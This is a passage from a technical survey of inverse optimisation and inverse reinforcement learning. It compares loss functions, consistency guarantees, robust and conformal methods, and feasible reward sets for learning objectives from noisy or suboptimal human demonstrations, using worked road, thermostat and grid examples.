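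The losses also differ in how hard they are to minimise. If the cost is a weighted sum of known features, the suboptimality loss is convex in the weights, because the minimum of several linear functions is concave and the loss subtracts it. A computer can then find the best weights without getting stuck at a local optimum. The learner must still normalise the weights to rule out setting them all to zero. The first-order loss is convex in the same case, and it also works for several people who react to each other's decisions.

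Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015) prove in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* that minimising the squared distance is NP-hard even for convex costs, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. However, the distance is easy to compute for any fixed θ, so their first algorithm tries every θ on a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which limits the method to about five parameters.

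### When more data lead to the right cost

The extra computation buys a guarantee that the easier losses lack. Aswani and colleagues prove that the parameters with the smallest average squared distance converge to the true ones under three main conditions:

- The record is the optimal decision plus an error with mean zero and finite variance, and the error is independent of the signal and of the optimal decision.
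- Every wrong θ predicts a different decision for some signals that actually occur.
- For every θ, the optimal decision is unique for almost all signals.

They also assume a convex problem in which the allowed decisions and parameters are bounded. The error can have any shape, including normal, Laplace or lopsided. To see why the mean is enough, write the record as x* + w, where x* is the optimal decision and w the error. For a candidate that predicts x, the expected squared distance is

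E(x* + w − x)² = E(x* − x)² + 2E[w(x* − x)] + E(w²)

The middle term is zero because w has mean zero and is independent of x* and the signal. The last term is the same for every candidate, so only the first depends on θ, and it is smallest when the prediction is right.

Aswani and colleagues also prove a weaker result about prediction. When the cost is strictly convex, so that each signal has a single best decision, the learned parameters eventually predict the records as well as any candidate can, measured by squared error. This holds even if none of the candidates is the true cost. It also holds if the errors have a nonzero mean, since the learner is predicting the records, errors included. When the cost isn't strictly convex, a tiny change in θ can make the best decision jump, and Aswani and colleagues can prove only a version in which predictions may be slightly suboptimal.

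Two earlier estimators fail both standards. Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd's estimator minimises violations of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints, and Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis's minimises the square of the first-order loss. Aswani and colleagues show this failure in an example where a person chooses x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + u)x. The true θ is 10, but the learner knows only that it is between 0 and 10. The signal u is 0 or 20, equally often. The best decision is 5 when u is 0 and 10 when u is 20 (it would be 15 without the upper limit on x). Each decision is recorded as 1 too low or 1 too high, so the records are 4, 6, 9 and 11, equally often.

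Squared distance gives the right answer, θ = 10. When u = 0, the records average 5, which implies θ = 10. When u = 20, every allowed θ predicts 10, so those records don't affect the estimate. With unlimited data, the estimator based on the first-order loss gives 9.84, and the one based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions gives 6.59. Records near the limit cause part of the error. If θ = 10, choosing 9 instead of 10 gives up 11 units of value, and a lower θ makes this apparent mistake smaller. The suboptimality loss has the same weakness. If the recording device capped readings at 10, so that the last two records were 9 and 10, the suboptimality loss would give 9, while squared distance would still give 10.

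In simulations with a linear cost, where the best decision is almost always at a limit, Aswani and colleagues' grid method had an average error of 0.0009 with 1,000 records. The two earlier estimators had errors of 0.82 and 0.48, hardly better than with 30 records. But consistency doesn't guarantee better results with small samples. In one test where the assumed cost was wrong, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker estimator predicted better than the grid method with 50 records or fewer. With 1,000 records, its excess prediction error was nearly eight times the grid method's.

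For problems with many parameters, Aswani and colleagues average the records from similar signals to remove the noise, then minimise the value lost by the averages. In the example with θ = 10, the averages are 5 and 10, which are both exactly optimal for that θ. The method requires known constraints and a cost that is linear in θ. In one simulation with 100 parameters and 1,000 records, the distance between the true and estimated parameters was 2.7, against 8.2 and 17.8 for the earlier estimators.

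The one test on real decisions used a thermostat in a university building in Berkeley. The model gives the occupant a cost of

θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)²

where x is the setting in °F and u is the outdoor temperature. The first term stands for saving energy and the second for comfort. After fitting 1,000 records, the grid method predicted 14,500 others with a mean squared error of 1.31, while the earlier estimators had errors of about 2.2. A typical miss was therefore 1.1 °F instead of 1.5 °F. The test used the same measure that the grid method minimises, and nobody knows the occupant's true preferences, so it is evidence about prediction alone.

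### Choosing a loss is choosing an assumption

Aswani and colleagues say that similar results hold for other losses, such as the absolute distance between the recorded and predicted decisions. A different loss requires different assumptions about the errors. Suppose the office worker sets her thermostat to 2 every day, but a colleague turns it up by 3 degrees on 30% of days before anyone records the setting. The error is then 0 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3.

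The sum of squared distances is smallest at the mean of the records, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, and the sum of absolute distances is smallest at their median, 2.0. Here the median is the right estimate, because the error has median zero and mean 0.9. Suppose instead that nobody else touches the thermostat and she sets it to 2.9, but a faulty sensor reads 0.9 degrees too low on 70% of days and 2.1 degrees too high on the rest. The records are the same, but the mean is now the right estimate, because the error has mean zero. To choose between the losses, the learner has to know something about where the errors come from.

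A wrong assumption about the mean doesn't ruin every parameter. In the model of the Berkeley thermostat, the best setting away from the limits is

x = (76θ₁ + θ₂ + u) / (1 + θ₁)

An error that averages 0.9 degrees at every outdoor temperature raises the average setting by the same amount throughout, so the estimate of θ₂ comes out too high by 0.9 × (1 + θ₁). The slope with respect to the outdoor temperature doesn't change, so the learner still estimates θ₁, the weight on saving energy, correctly. If the colleague turned up the thermostat only on cold days, however, the slope would be wrong too, and so would the estimate of θ₁.

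The suboptimality loss comes with an assumption of its own. In the Boltzmann model, the negative logarithm of a decision's probability, divided by the inverse temperature, is

f(y) + (1/β) log Σ exp(−β f(x))

As β grows, the second term approaches −min f(x), so the whole expression approaches the value lost. Minimising the value lost is therefore like fitting a Boltzmann model of someone who almost never errs.

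Minimizing the average loss can give badly wrong weights when the person sometimes errs. The commuter takes the quicker road 80% of the time and avoids the dangerous junction 95% of the time. Suppose the learner observes equal numbers of each kind of choice and requires the weights w_T on saving ten minutes and w_J on avoiding the junction to be non-negative and add up to 1. The commuter gives up w_T in 20% of the first kind of choice and w_J in 5% of the second, so her average loss is (0.2w_T + 0.05w_J)/2. This is smallest when w_T = 0, so the learner concludes that she doesn't care about time at all, even though she usually takes the quicker road.

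### Decisions at a limit

Even perfect records may not reveal θ. If the office worker always sets the thermostat to its maximum of 6, her ideal could be any value of 6 or more, and all three losses are zero for each of these values. The learner can predict her settings perfectly but can't tell what she would do with a thermostat that went higher. Aswani and colleagues' second condition fails here, because different parameters predict the same decision for every signal.

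They point out that variation in the signal can solve this problem. Suppose the learner knows that the person's ideal is 3 degrees lower on mild days than on hot ones. If she chooses 6 on hot days and 5 on mild days, and the limit doesn't bind on mild days, her ideal must be 5 on mild days and therefore 8 on hot days. The learner needs only some days on which the limit doesn't bind, but it must also know how the signal shifts her ideal.

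Limits also make it harder to assume that errors have mean zero. Suppose a thermostat's upper limit is 6, which is also a person's ideal setting. A faulty sensor can read 7 when the thermostat is at 6, but a careless person can only set it too low. If she stops one degree short half the time, her settings average 5.5, so squared distance gives an ideal of 5.5. Aswani and colleagues list bounded rationality, where people settle for less than the best decision, as one source of noise. Their mean-zero condition is much more plausible for measurement error, at least when the best decision is often at a limit.

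A choice between two options is the extreme case. If we code the options as 0 and 1, someone who ought to choose 1 can err only downwards, so her errors can't have mean zero. The squared distance is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. Apart from ties, minimising it is therefore the same as maximum score, which relies on the median rather than the mean.

### Preparing for a range of distributions

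Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues account for many possible distributions of signals and decisions at once when fitting the learner. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. Other versions of the Wasserstein distance penalise long moves more heavily. All distributions within some radius of the recorded data form a Wasserstein ball.

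The learner then chooses the cost parameters whose loss is smallest under the worst distribution in the ball, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. The loss can be averaged over all cases or over, say, the worst 10%. If the ball contains the distribution of error-free decisions, the loss on future error-free decisions is guaranteed to be no higher than the computed worst case. This holds even if the true cost is not among the candidates.

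For the ball to be big enough with, say, 95% confidence, its radius must cover both sampling error and the distance between the distributions of noisy and error-free decisions. Sampling error shrinks as the data accumulate, but slowly if each record contains many numbers. If the signal and the decision together consist of ten numbers, halving this part of the radius takes about 1,000 times as many records. More data don't reduce the distance between the two distributions, and the learner must know an upper limit on it in advance. The method also requires the distribution of the records to have thin tails.

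The office worker example shows how much such a limit can help. Turning 30% of her records back by 3 degrees takes 0.9 units of work, which is the distance between the noisy and true distributions. If the learner knows that she chooses the same setting every day and that the distance is at most 1, the setting must be between 1.9 and 2.25. With a limit of 1.5, it could be between 1.4 and 3.5, which includes both 2 and 2.9. The robust method returns a single cost, not a range.

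If the radius is too small, the ball can be empty, because it includes only distributions in which every decision is allowed. Suppose the office worker always chooses 6, the highest setting, and the sensor error is uniform between −1 and 1. Half the records are then above 6, by half a degree on average, so moving them back to 6 takes 0.25 units of work. With unlimited data, a ball with a radius below 0.25 is empty, and the worst case is undefined. A radius that allows only for sampling error shrinks towards zero as data accumulates, so it will eventually be too small.

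If the ball is empty, the learner can tell that it has underestimated the noise. A radius between 0.25 and 0.5 is more dangerous because the learner gets no such warning. The true distribution, in which every setting is 6, is at a distance of 0.5 because the average error is half a degree. With a radius of 0.3, the ball isn't empty and the method gives an answer, but the certificate doesn't cover the true distribution, which lies outside the ball.

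For linear costs and the suboptimality loss, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues turn the problem into a convex one that standard software can solve. For quadratic costs, even computing the worst case for one candidate is NP-hard, so they use a conservative approximation. They report that in numerical tests their method often did better on new data than the methods of Aswani and colleagues and of Bertsimas and colleagues. If the cost curves strongly enough, a certificate that bounds the value lost also bounds the squared distance between predicted and error-free decisions. It doesn't bound the distance between the learned and true parameters, because an office worker whose ideal temperature is above the thermostat's highest setting may choose that setting whatever the exact ideal is.

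If a sensor causes the errors, the learner should predict what the person really chose. If the person is boundedly rational and settles for decisions whose cost is within δ of the minimum, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues argue that the learner should predict those decisions. Their loss counts only the excess cost beyond δ. When nothing else disturbs the records, the learner can estimate δ as the smallest value consistent with all of them, but a single outlier can inflate this estimate.

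### A set of parameters with a coverage guarantee

In *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, Lin, Delage and Chan (2024) attribute the error to people's beliefs about costs. In routing, for example, each driver has her own noisy estimate of how slow each road is and takes the route that is best by that estimate. A routing service wants to learn from many drivers' choices and recommend routes that are actually good and also look good to drivers, who may otherwise ignore the advice.

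They use a small example to show how a single estimate can fail. In terms of roads, a driver can cross a bridge, take a ten-kilometre detour, or mix the two in any proportion. The true cost of a crossing is the same as that of one kilometre of driving, 0.71 units, so the bridge is much better. If we plot the cost of a kilometre horizontally and the cost of a crossing vertically, the true costs lie at 45 degrees, and the drivers' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. About 6% of drivers therefore think a crossing costs more than ten kilometres and take the detour.

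The suboptimality loss is zero for every driver if a crossing costs exactly as much as ten kilometres, because both routes are then optimal. The learner chooses this estimate, even though 94% of drivers took the bridge. The service then rates the two routes equally and recommends a random mixture, which costs 3.18 units more than the bridge on average. Lengthening the detour can make this extra cost arbitrarily large. The squared distance would also be zero, which is why Aswani and colleagues require a unique optimal decision. Lin and colleagues show that the Wasserstein method doesn't help either, because the same estimate is one of its solutions.

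Their remedy is to learn a set of parameters and recommend the decision whose worst cost over the set is lowest. They build the set in three steps:

1. Split the records into a training part and a validation part, and estimate the parameters from the first part by any method.
2. For each validation record, find the parameters that make the recorded decision exactly optimal and point in the direction closest to the estimate. Note the angle between the two.
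3. Choose an angle α large enough to include the required share of the validation records, such as 90%, with a small correction for their limited number. The set contains all directions within α of the estimate.

If the next driver comes from the same population, the set has at least a 90% chance of containing parameters that make her decision optimal. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The new driver's angle is as likely as any validation driver's to have a given rank among all the angles, so it exceeds the 90% mark at most 10% of the time. This is the idea behind conformal prediction, a general method for putting reliable ranges around forecasts. The guarantee requires that each recorded decision be optimal under some parameters, and it would no longer hold if the service moved to a city with different drivers.

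The guarantee doesn't mean that the set has a 90% probability of containing the true parameters. In the bridge example, the estimate makes every recorded decision optimal, so all the angles are zero and the third step gives α = 0. The set then contains only the bad estimate, which is 39 degrees from the truth. It has perfect coverage, but the service still recommends a random mixture. Lin and colleagues get a good result in this example by setting α to 45 degrees themselves. The service then always recommends the bridge, and the average loss perceived by the drivers falls from 4.55 to 0.16 units.

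They also prove limits on the loss from a recommendation, both the actual loss and the loss drivers perceive. These limits assume that the set covers every future decision, not just 90% of them. The limit on the actual loss grows with the distance between the drivers' average belief and the truth, so it offers little protection against a mistake that most drivers share.

Lin and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with noisy beliefs who solved either a shortest-path problem with 120 unknown costs or a knapsack problem, in which a person picks the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. With 50 validation records, the sets covered more decisions than required, and with 100 or 200, coverage was closer to the target. Compared with recommendations from a single estimate, the method reduced the extra cost by 20 to 30% for the shortest-path problem and by 40 to 57% for the knapsack problem,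 depending on the required coverage. It reduced the loss as people perceived it by 14 to 23%. With only 160 records to divide between training and validation, the method did not help on the shortest-path problem.

The simulated people's errors raised all the costs by about the same proportion on average, which hardly affects the choice of route. The improvement therefore comes from handling errors that differ from person to person. The simulations do not show how well the method would work if most drivers underestimated the delay on the same road.

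## Can a bound on the demonstrators' errors replace a noise distribution?

A conformal set keeps the costs close enough to an estimate. A learner can also choose which rewards to keep based on the demonstrators' errors. Given a bound ε on how far a demonstrator falls short of the best policy, it can discard every reward under which she would fall short by more than ε. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set, and ε is the suboptimality bound.

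Suppose two drivers share the commuter's objective, and we measure value in minutes. When they must choose between saving 20 minutes and avoiding the dangerous junction, a hurried driver always saves the time and a cautious driver always avoids the junction. If the hurried driver's choice loses at most 5 minutes of value per trip, avoiding the junction is worth at most 25 minutes. If the cautious driver's choice loses at most 3, it is worth at least 17. This range doesn't depend on how often either driver errs or why. The same bound can hold whether the cause is distraction, habit or a false belief about the junction, so the method can handle a mistake that repeats every day. Such a mistake would mislead a method that assumes errors average out.

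### From fitted slack to a known bound

An early version of this idea allowed for imperfect teachers without knowing how imperfect they were. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted mobile robots to learn the cost of different kinds of terrain from example routes. Their method looks for weights w under which each example beats every alternative by a margin L, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the example. Each example i also gets a slack ζᵢ, which lets it miss the margin:

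w·fᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ w·f + L(f) for every alternative route

Here fᵢ lists the feature totals of the example, and f lists those of the alternative. The learner minimises the squared length of w plus a penalty on the slack.

L is never negative, so the slack is at least as large as the value the teacher loses under the learned weights. But the learner fits the slack along with the weights, so the slack contains no outside information about the teacher. If all the teachers take the same bad route, weights that favour this route need little slack.

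*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner knows a limit on the demonstrators' errors in advance. For example, a racing team can watch both its champion and its test drivers. The learner knows that the champion is optimal and has an upper bound on how much value each test driver loses from any state.

Every reward that makes the champion optimal has the form

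r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − g(s,a)

where V is a free function of the state, as in potential shaping. The shortfall g is zero for the actions she takes and can be any non-negative number for the others, as long as rewards stay between 0 and 1. A test driver limits g. In the simplest case, the champion takes one action, the test driver takes another, and nothing later depends on the choice. If the test driver loses at most 0.2, the champion's action is better by somewhere between 0 and 0.2.

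Test drivers are useful when they behave differently from the champion and still lose little. One who copies the champion adds nothing, and neither does one who might lose any amount. How often a driver takes an action matters too, because a driver who takes it on only a tenth of her visits to a state could lose ten times as much each time as one who always takes it, within the same bound. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating the smaller set can take more data, especially when the extra experts rarely take some of their actions.

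### When nobody is optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require any demonstrator to be optimal. Each demonstrator k has a bound ε_k on their error, and the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy every bound. Rewards are normalised to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all states and actions.

Let d_k(s,a) be the share of her time, discounted and scaled to total 1, that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s. A reward r belongs to the set exactly when some function v satisfies two groups of linear constraints:

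v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action

(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ d_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator

The constraints in the top line make v(s) at least as large as the value of the best policy from s. In the bottom line, the first sum is therefore at least the best policy's average return, and the second is demonstrator k's return. Their difference is at least her true loss, so keeping the difference within ε_k also keeps her true loss within ε_k. Because all the constraints are linear in r and v, standard software can search the set.

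With one state, v is unnecessary. Suppose three roads a, b and c lead to work, and the choice has no later consequences. A steady driver always takes a, and the bound on her error is 0.1. A switching driver takes a and b equally often, and the bound on her error is 0.2. The switching driver's average reward is halfway between the rewards of a and b.

| Reward for a, b and c | Steady driver loses | Switching driver loses | In the set? |
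|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.175 | Yes |
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The steady driver's bound leaves 40% of all possible rewards, and adding the switching driver's bound cuts this to 22%, because hers means that road b cannot be very bad. Road c may still be the best of the three, as in the second row, though nobody took it.

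### What another demonstrator adds

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when the bound on the new demonstrator's loss is smaller than the largest loss that demonstrator would have under any reward in the set. In the three-road example, a driver who always takes b has a largest loss of 0.4, so knowing only that she loses at most 0.5 doesn't shrink the set.

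They also give a simpler condition that guarantees shrinkage:

ε′ < α / n

Here ε′ is the newcomer's bound, n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators used, and α is the share of her time that she spends on other pairs. The proof uses a reward that assigns the same value to every pair the earlier demonstrators used and zero to all others. They lose nothing under this reward, while the newcomer loses α/n. When the switching driver joins the steady one, n is 1 and α is 0.5, so her bound of 0.2 is low enough. The condition is very strict in larger problems. If earlier demonstrators used 1,000 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of her time on other pairs, her bound must be below 0.0002. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation, which makes the average reward tiny when there are many pairs.

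Shrinking the set is only useful if it closes in on the right rewards. Kim and colleagues measure this by the gap, the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward in the set. They prove two upper limits on the gap, both assuming that the bounds don't exclude any correct reward.

One limit on the gap is useful only when a demonstrator is close to optimal. The gap is at most ε plus the distance between the demonstrator's behaviour and the optimal policy's, which is the sum of the absolute differences in how they spend their time. A weighted average of several demonstrators can replace the single demonstrator. If a is the best road, the steady driver's distance is 0, so the gap is at most 0.1. The gap reaches this limit because the reward in the fourth row makes b better than a by 0.1. With only the switching driver, the limit would be 1 + 0.2, which is useless because no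 policy can lose more than 1.

The other limit doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. Suppose the optimal policy loses more than δ under some wrong reward. If a demonstrator does at least ε − δ worse than the optimal policy under that reward, she loses more than ε in total, so her bound excludes it. If the demonstrators' bounds exclude every such reward in this way, the gap is at most δ. Each bound used must also be nearly tight, meaning that the demonstrator loses between ε − δ and ε under some correct reward.

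This condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the reward is positive for an action that the optimal policy never takes and zero for all others, the optimal policy gets no reward. It then can't do better than any demonstrator, and the argument fails. The theorem only applies if δ is at least the largest share of time that any policy can spend on such an action. With three roads this share is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

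### A bound needs a unit

The bounds in the three-road example allow any road to be the best. Multiplying any reward by 0.1 and then adding the same amount to every entry, so that the total is 1 again, gives a new reward that ranks all policies as the old one did. For example, a reward of 1 for c and 0 for the other roads becomes 0.4 for c and 0.3 for each of the others. No policy can lose more than 0.1 under the new reward, so it satisfies every bound of 0.1 or more. A smaller factor works for smaller bounds, so if every demonstrator's bound is above zero, the set contains a reward for every ranking of policies that any reward could produce.

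Kim and colleagues' normalisation fixes the total reward but not the differences between rewards, and only differences affect choices. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a demonstrator chose well. If the three roads have rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the steady driver loses only 0.1, even though her road is tied for the worst.

This problem didn't arise for the two drivers at the junction because we measured their losses in minutes, and with the value of a minute fixed, the learner can't shrink the reward to satisfy the bounds. Poiani and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their champion has a bound of zero, and shrinking a reward never turns a positive loss into zero.

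Kim and colleagues suggest a third solution for when one demonstrator is known to outperform another by at least some margin. If the steady driver earns at least 0.1 more than the switching driver, then a is better than b by at least 0.2. This rules out the flat reward in the last row of the table. When several demonstrators are ranked in a chain, the margins add up, so the rewards of the best and worst policies must differ by at least the total.

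### A grid with shortcuts and a small language model

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the traveller to another square. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal takes the best route without it. In one experiment, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the next knows two, and so on up to one who knows all 20. In the other experiment, each demonstrator knows a different single portal, so adding demonstrators increases coverage even though each one is still bad. The learner received 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator.

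The score is the amount that the truly optimal policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With one portal each, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. The maximum-entropy learner treats frequent behavior as evidence of what is good, so more demonstrators hardly help it. Kim and colleagues also prove that frequent behavior can mislead this learner even when the data include an excellent demonstrator. If enough other demonstrators always make the same mistake, their data outweigh hers at any fixed β above zero. Giving each of them an error bound of 1 removes their influence on the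 feasible set. A maximum-entropy learner could also remove their influence if it could set their β to zero.

The researchers built the maximum-entropy method for this comparison and chose the settings for both methods. They used a bound of 0.1 and a β of 1 for every demonstrator, from the one who knew a single portal to the one who knew them all, so the bound was not based on anyone's skill. Fixing β also put the maximum-entropy learner at a disadvantage. It usually adjusts the amount of noise by scaling the reward, which it couldn't do here because the rewards had to add up to 1.

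With every bound at 0.1, the set contained a reward for every ranking, so the result depends heavily on how the learner chose among them. It chose the reward that maximised the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy. Some such rule is essential because a flat reward, which contains no information, satisfies all the bounds and gets a perfect score of zero.

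Kim and colleagues' theorem about coverage doesn't explain the fall from 0.389 to 0.043, although they say it predicts it. The theorem can't guarantee a gap below 0.6 in this grid, because a traveller can go to a square near the middle and stay there by trying to enter a portal that doesn't exist. The optimal policy never does this, but a rough calculation shows that another policy could spend about 60% of its discounted time this way.

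The other test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model scored the correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool name. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five and averaged 0.702. The maximum-entropy method averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

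Only the feasible-set method received a baseline answer, in which every tool name was "unknown". Subtracting this answer from a demonstration cancels the "unknown" calls and leaves only the calls that the demonstrator got right. The baseline therefore identified the mistakes in the demonstrations for the learner. Giving it to the maximum-entropy method as well would show how much of the difference between the methods' results comes from the bounds.

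### When the bound is wrong

Suppose the true reward is 0.60 for road a, 0.10 for b and 0.30 for c. The switching driver then loses 0.25, but the learner uses an upper bound of 0.2 on her loss. It therefore discards the true reward and keeps others, including the one that makes c the best road.

The learner could not detect this error from the data. Unlike a Wasserstein ball, this feasible set is never empty, because it always contains the flat reward. If the learner lowered both drivers' bounds to zero, it would keep only the rewards that make a and b equally good and c no better. A bound that is too low therefore leads the learner to treat mistakes as harmless. A bound that is too high is safer because the set still contains the true reward, but the set also contains more wrong ones. Known margins between demonstrators provide a partial check. If the learner also knew that the steady driver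 earns at least 0.1 more than the switching driver, bounds of zero would contradict this and the set would be empty.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high values and gradually lowering them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires a performance measure that doesn't depend on the learned reward, and anyone with such a measure could use it to estimate the demonstrators' losses directly.

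The bounds are also hard to obtain because they refer to losses under the objective that the learner is trying to find. A racing team can measure how much slower a test driver is than the champion, but if lap time is all that matters, the team already knows the objective. The method makes most sense when people can judge a result as a whole but can't explain their judgment. For example, a passenger may be confident that a trip was worse than the best possible one by no more than the equivalent of a five-minute delay, but not know how she weighs time against danger.

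### Ranking the demonstrators

Judging which of two demonstrations is better is easier than judging how far each is from perfect. Daniel Brown and colleagues' T-REX, from 2019, learns from rankings of demonstrations. According to Kim and colleagues, it applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total reward along each trajectory, so it assumes a logistic noise distribution for whoever ranks the demonstrations but none for the demonstrators. D-REX, from 2020, needs no human ranking. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy, and assumes that noisier versions are worse.

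A learner that trusts the rankings completely can also treat them as constraints and drop the logistic assumption. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses both rankings and suboptimality bounds to narrow the same feasible set. If the steady driver ranks above the switching driver, a must be at least as good as b, which rules out the reward of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 that satisfied both bounds. Shrinking the reward doesn't affect this constraint, so a ranking doesn't need a unit. But a ranking compares the drivers only with each other and not with the best policy, so it doesn't limit how much better c might be.

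Rankings also fail when demonstrators are equally good at different things. For example, nobody can usefully rank 20 travellers who each know one portal. Kim and colleagues left T-REX and D-REX out of their grid experiment partly for this reason. They say the ranking method did worse than the other two in that setting, but they give no figures.

They do give an example in which T-REX learns the wrong reward from correct rankings. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take a mediocre one, and a fourth always takes a bad one. The ranker places each of the first three above the fourth. The mediocre action appears in more winning demonstrations, so the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to it and none to the best action. However, the ranker never compares the best demonstrator with the two mediocre ones, and adding those two comparisons would move all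 the reward to the best action. The example therefore shows a problem with incomplete rankings more than with rankings in general.

### Acting on a set

A robot or navigation system has to act even if many rewards remain possible. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes one approach, which is to plan with the average reward, or centroid, of the set. A policy's average value under many rewards equals its value under their average, so a learner can use the centroid to find the policy with the smallest average loss.

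They derive simple formulas for three behavioural models. For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to each action she took and 0 to the alternatives in the states she visited. For the maximum-entropy model, the centroid is ln π(a|s), which is the cyclist's reward with v = 0. Planning with this reward tends to repeat the demonstrator's most frequent actions. When the shuttle runs, it would keep the cyclist on the hill. If v is really 2 units higher there, she would do 0.41 units a day better by riding down.

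The average also depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the learner sees any demonstrations. Their weighting treats all relevant policies equally in the original environment, but not necessarily in a new one. They don't give a formula for demonstrators with a suboptimality bound, but the average is easy to compute directly with three roads.

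Kim and colleagues instead choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy. The baseline can be any policy that is clearly worse than theirs, such as choosing at random. In the three-road example, this rule gives c a reward of zero, because the random baseline sometimes takes c and the demonstrators never do, so a low reward for c increases the demonstrators' advantage. Using this rule amounts to assuming that an option nobody tried is bad.

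A third approach is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss over the set is smallest. The table compares the three approaches, with random choice as the baseline.

| | Reward for a, b and c | All roads open | Road a closes | Largest possible loss if a closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.47, 0.31, 0.22 | Take a | Take b | 0.40 |
| Largest difference from baseline | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | Take a | Take b | 0.40 |
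| Worst case | No single reward | Take a | Take b 58% of the time, c 42% | 0.23 |

All three recommend *a* while it is open, so the choice between them matters only if conditions change. When *a* closes, the worst-case rule divides the trips between *b* and *c* because the set allows either to be much better than the other. This is sensible for someone who must avoid a large loss, but it wastes trips on *c* if *c* is as bad as the drivers' behaviour suggests.

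Finding the worst-case policy is computationally hard in general. Comparing two given policies is much easier, because the learner only has to find the largest and smallest difference in value that the set of possible rewards allows. In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person with preferences about three kinds of object on a road, and asked how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left. One demonstration and five comparisons were consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while a learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so she preferred steering right, but the six pieces of feedback weren't enough to establish this because the range includes zero.

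## Can the human's errors be learned together with the objective?

A bound on a person's errors has to come from a source other than the demonstrations, so it would be more convenient to learn the errors from the same demonstrations as the objective. Some earlier methods did this by estimating a single number, such as β, or the shape of a distribution that satisfied conditions such as independence. But people's errors are often systematic, and nobody has a complete list of human biases. The hardest version of the problem therefore assumes nothing about how a person's actions depend on her objective.

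### Any reward fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two unknowns, her reward R and her planner p. The planner is a behavioural model that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all her skill, biases and false beliefs. The learner is given her policy π for every situation, so further observation would add nothing, and it looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

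Every reward belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits the policy π, because a planner can produce π whatever reward it is given. New environments don't necessarily help. Watching the cyclist after the shuttle started narrowed down her reward because the learner had a correct model of how she planned. Without that model, the learner could pair any reward with a planner that produces one behaviour with the shuttle and another without it.

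Suppose the commuter always takes the quicker road. The natural explanation is that she wants to save time and plans well, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe three others that would fit anybody's behaviour:

- She has no preferences at all, and her planner always produces the same habits.
- She values each action she takes for its own sake. The reward is 1 for those actions and 0 for all others, and her planner picks the highest immediate reward.
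- She dislikes each action she takes. The reward is −1 for those actions and 0 for all others, and her planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

They call these pairs degenerate. Under the first, nothing can help or harm her; under the second, she never makes a mistake; and under the third, everything she does is a mistake. The second is not so unusual, since Lazzati and Metelli's averaging produced the same reward for an optimal demonstrator in the states she visited.

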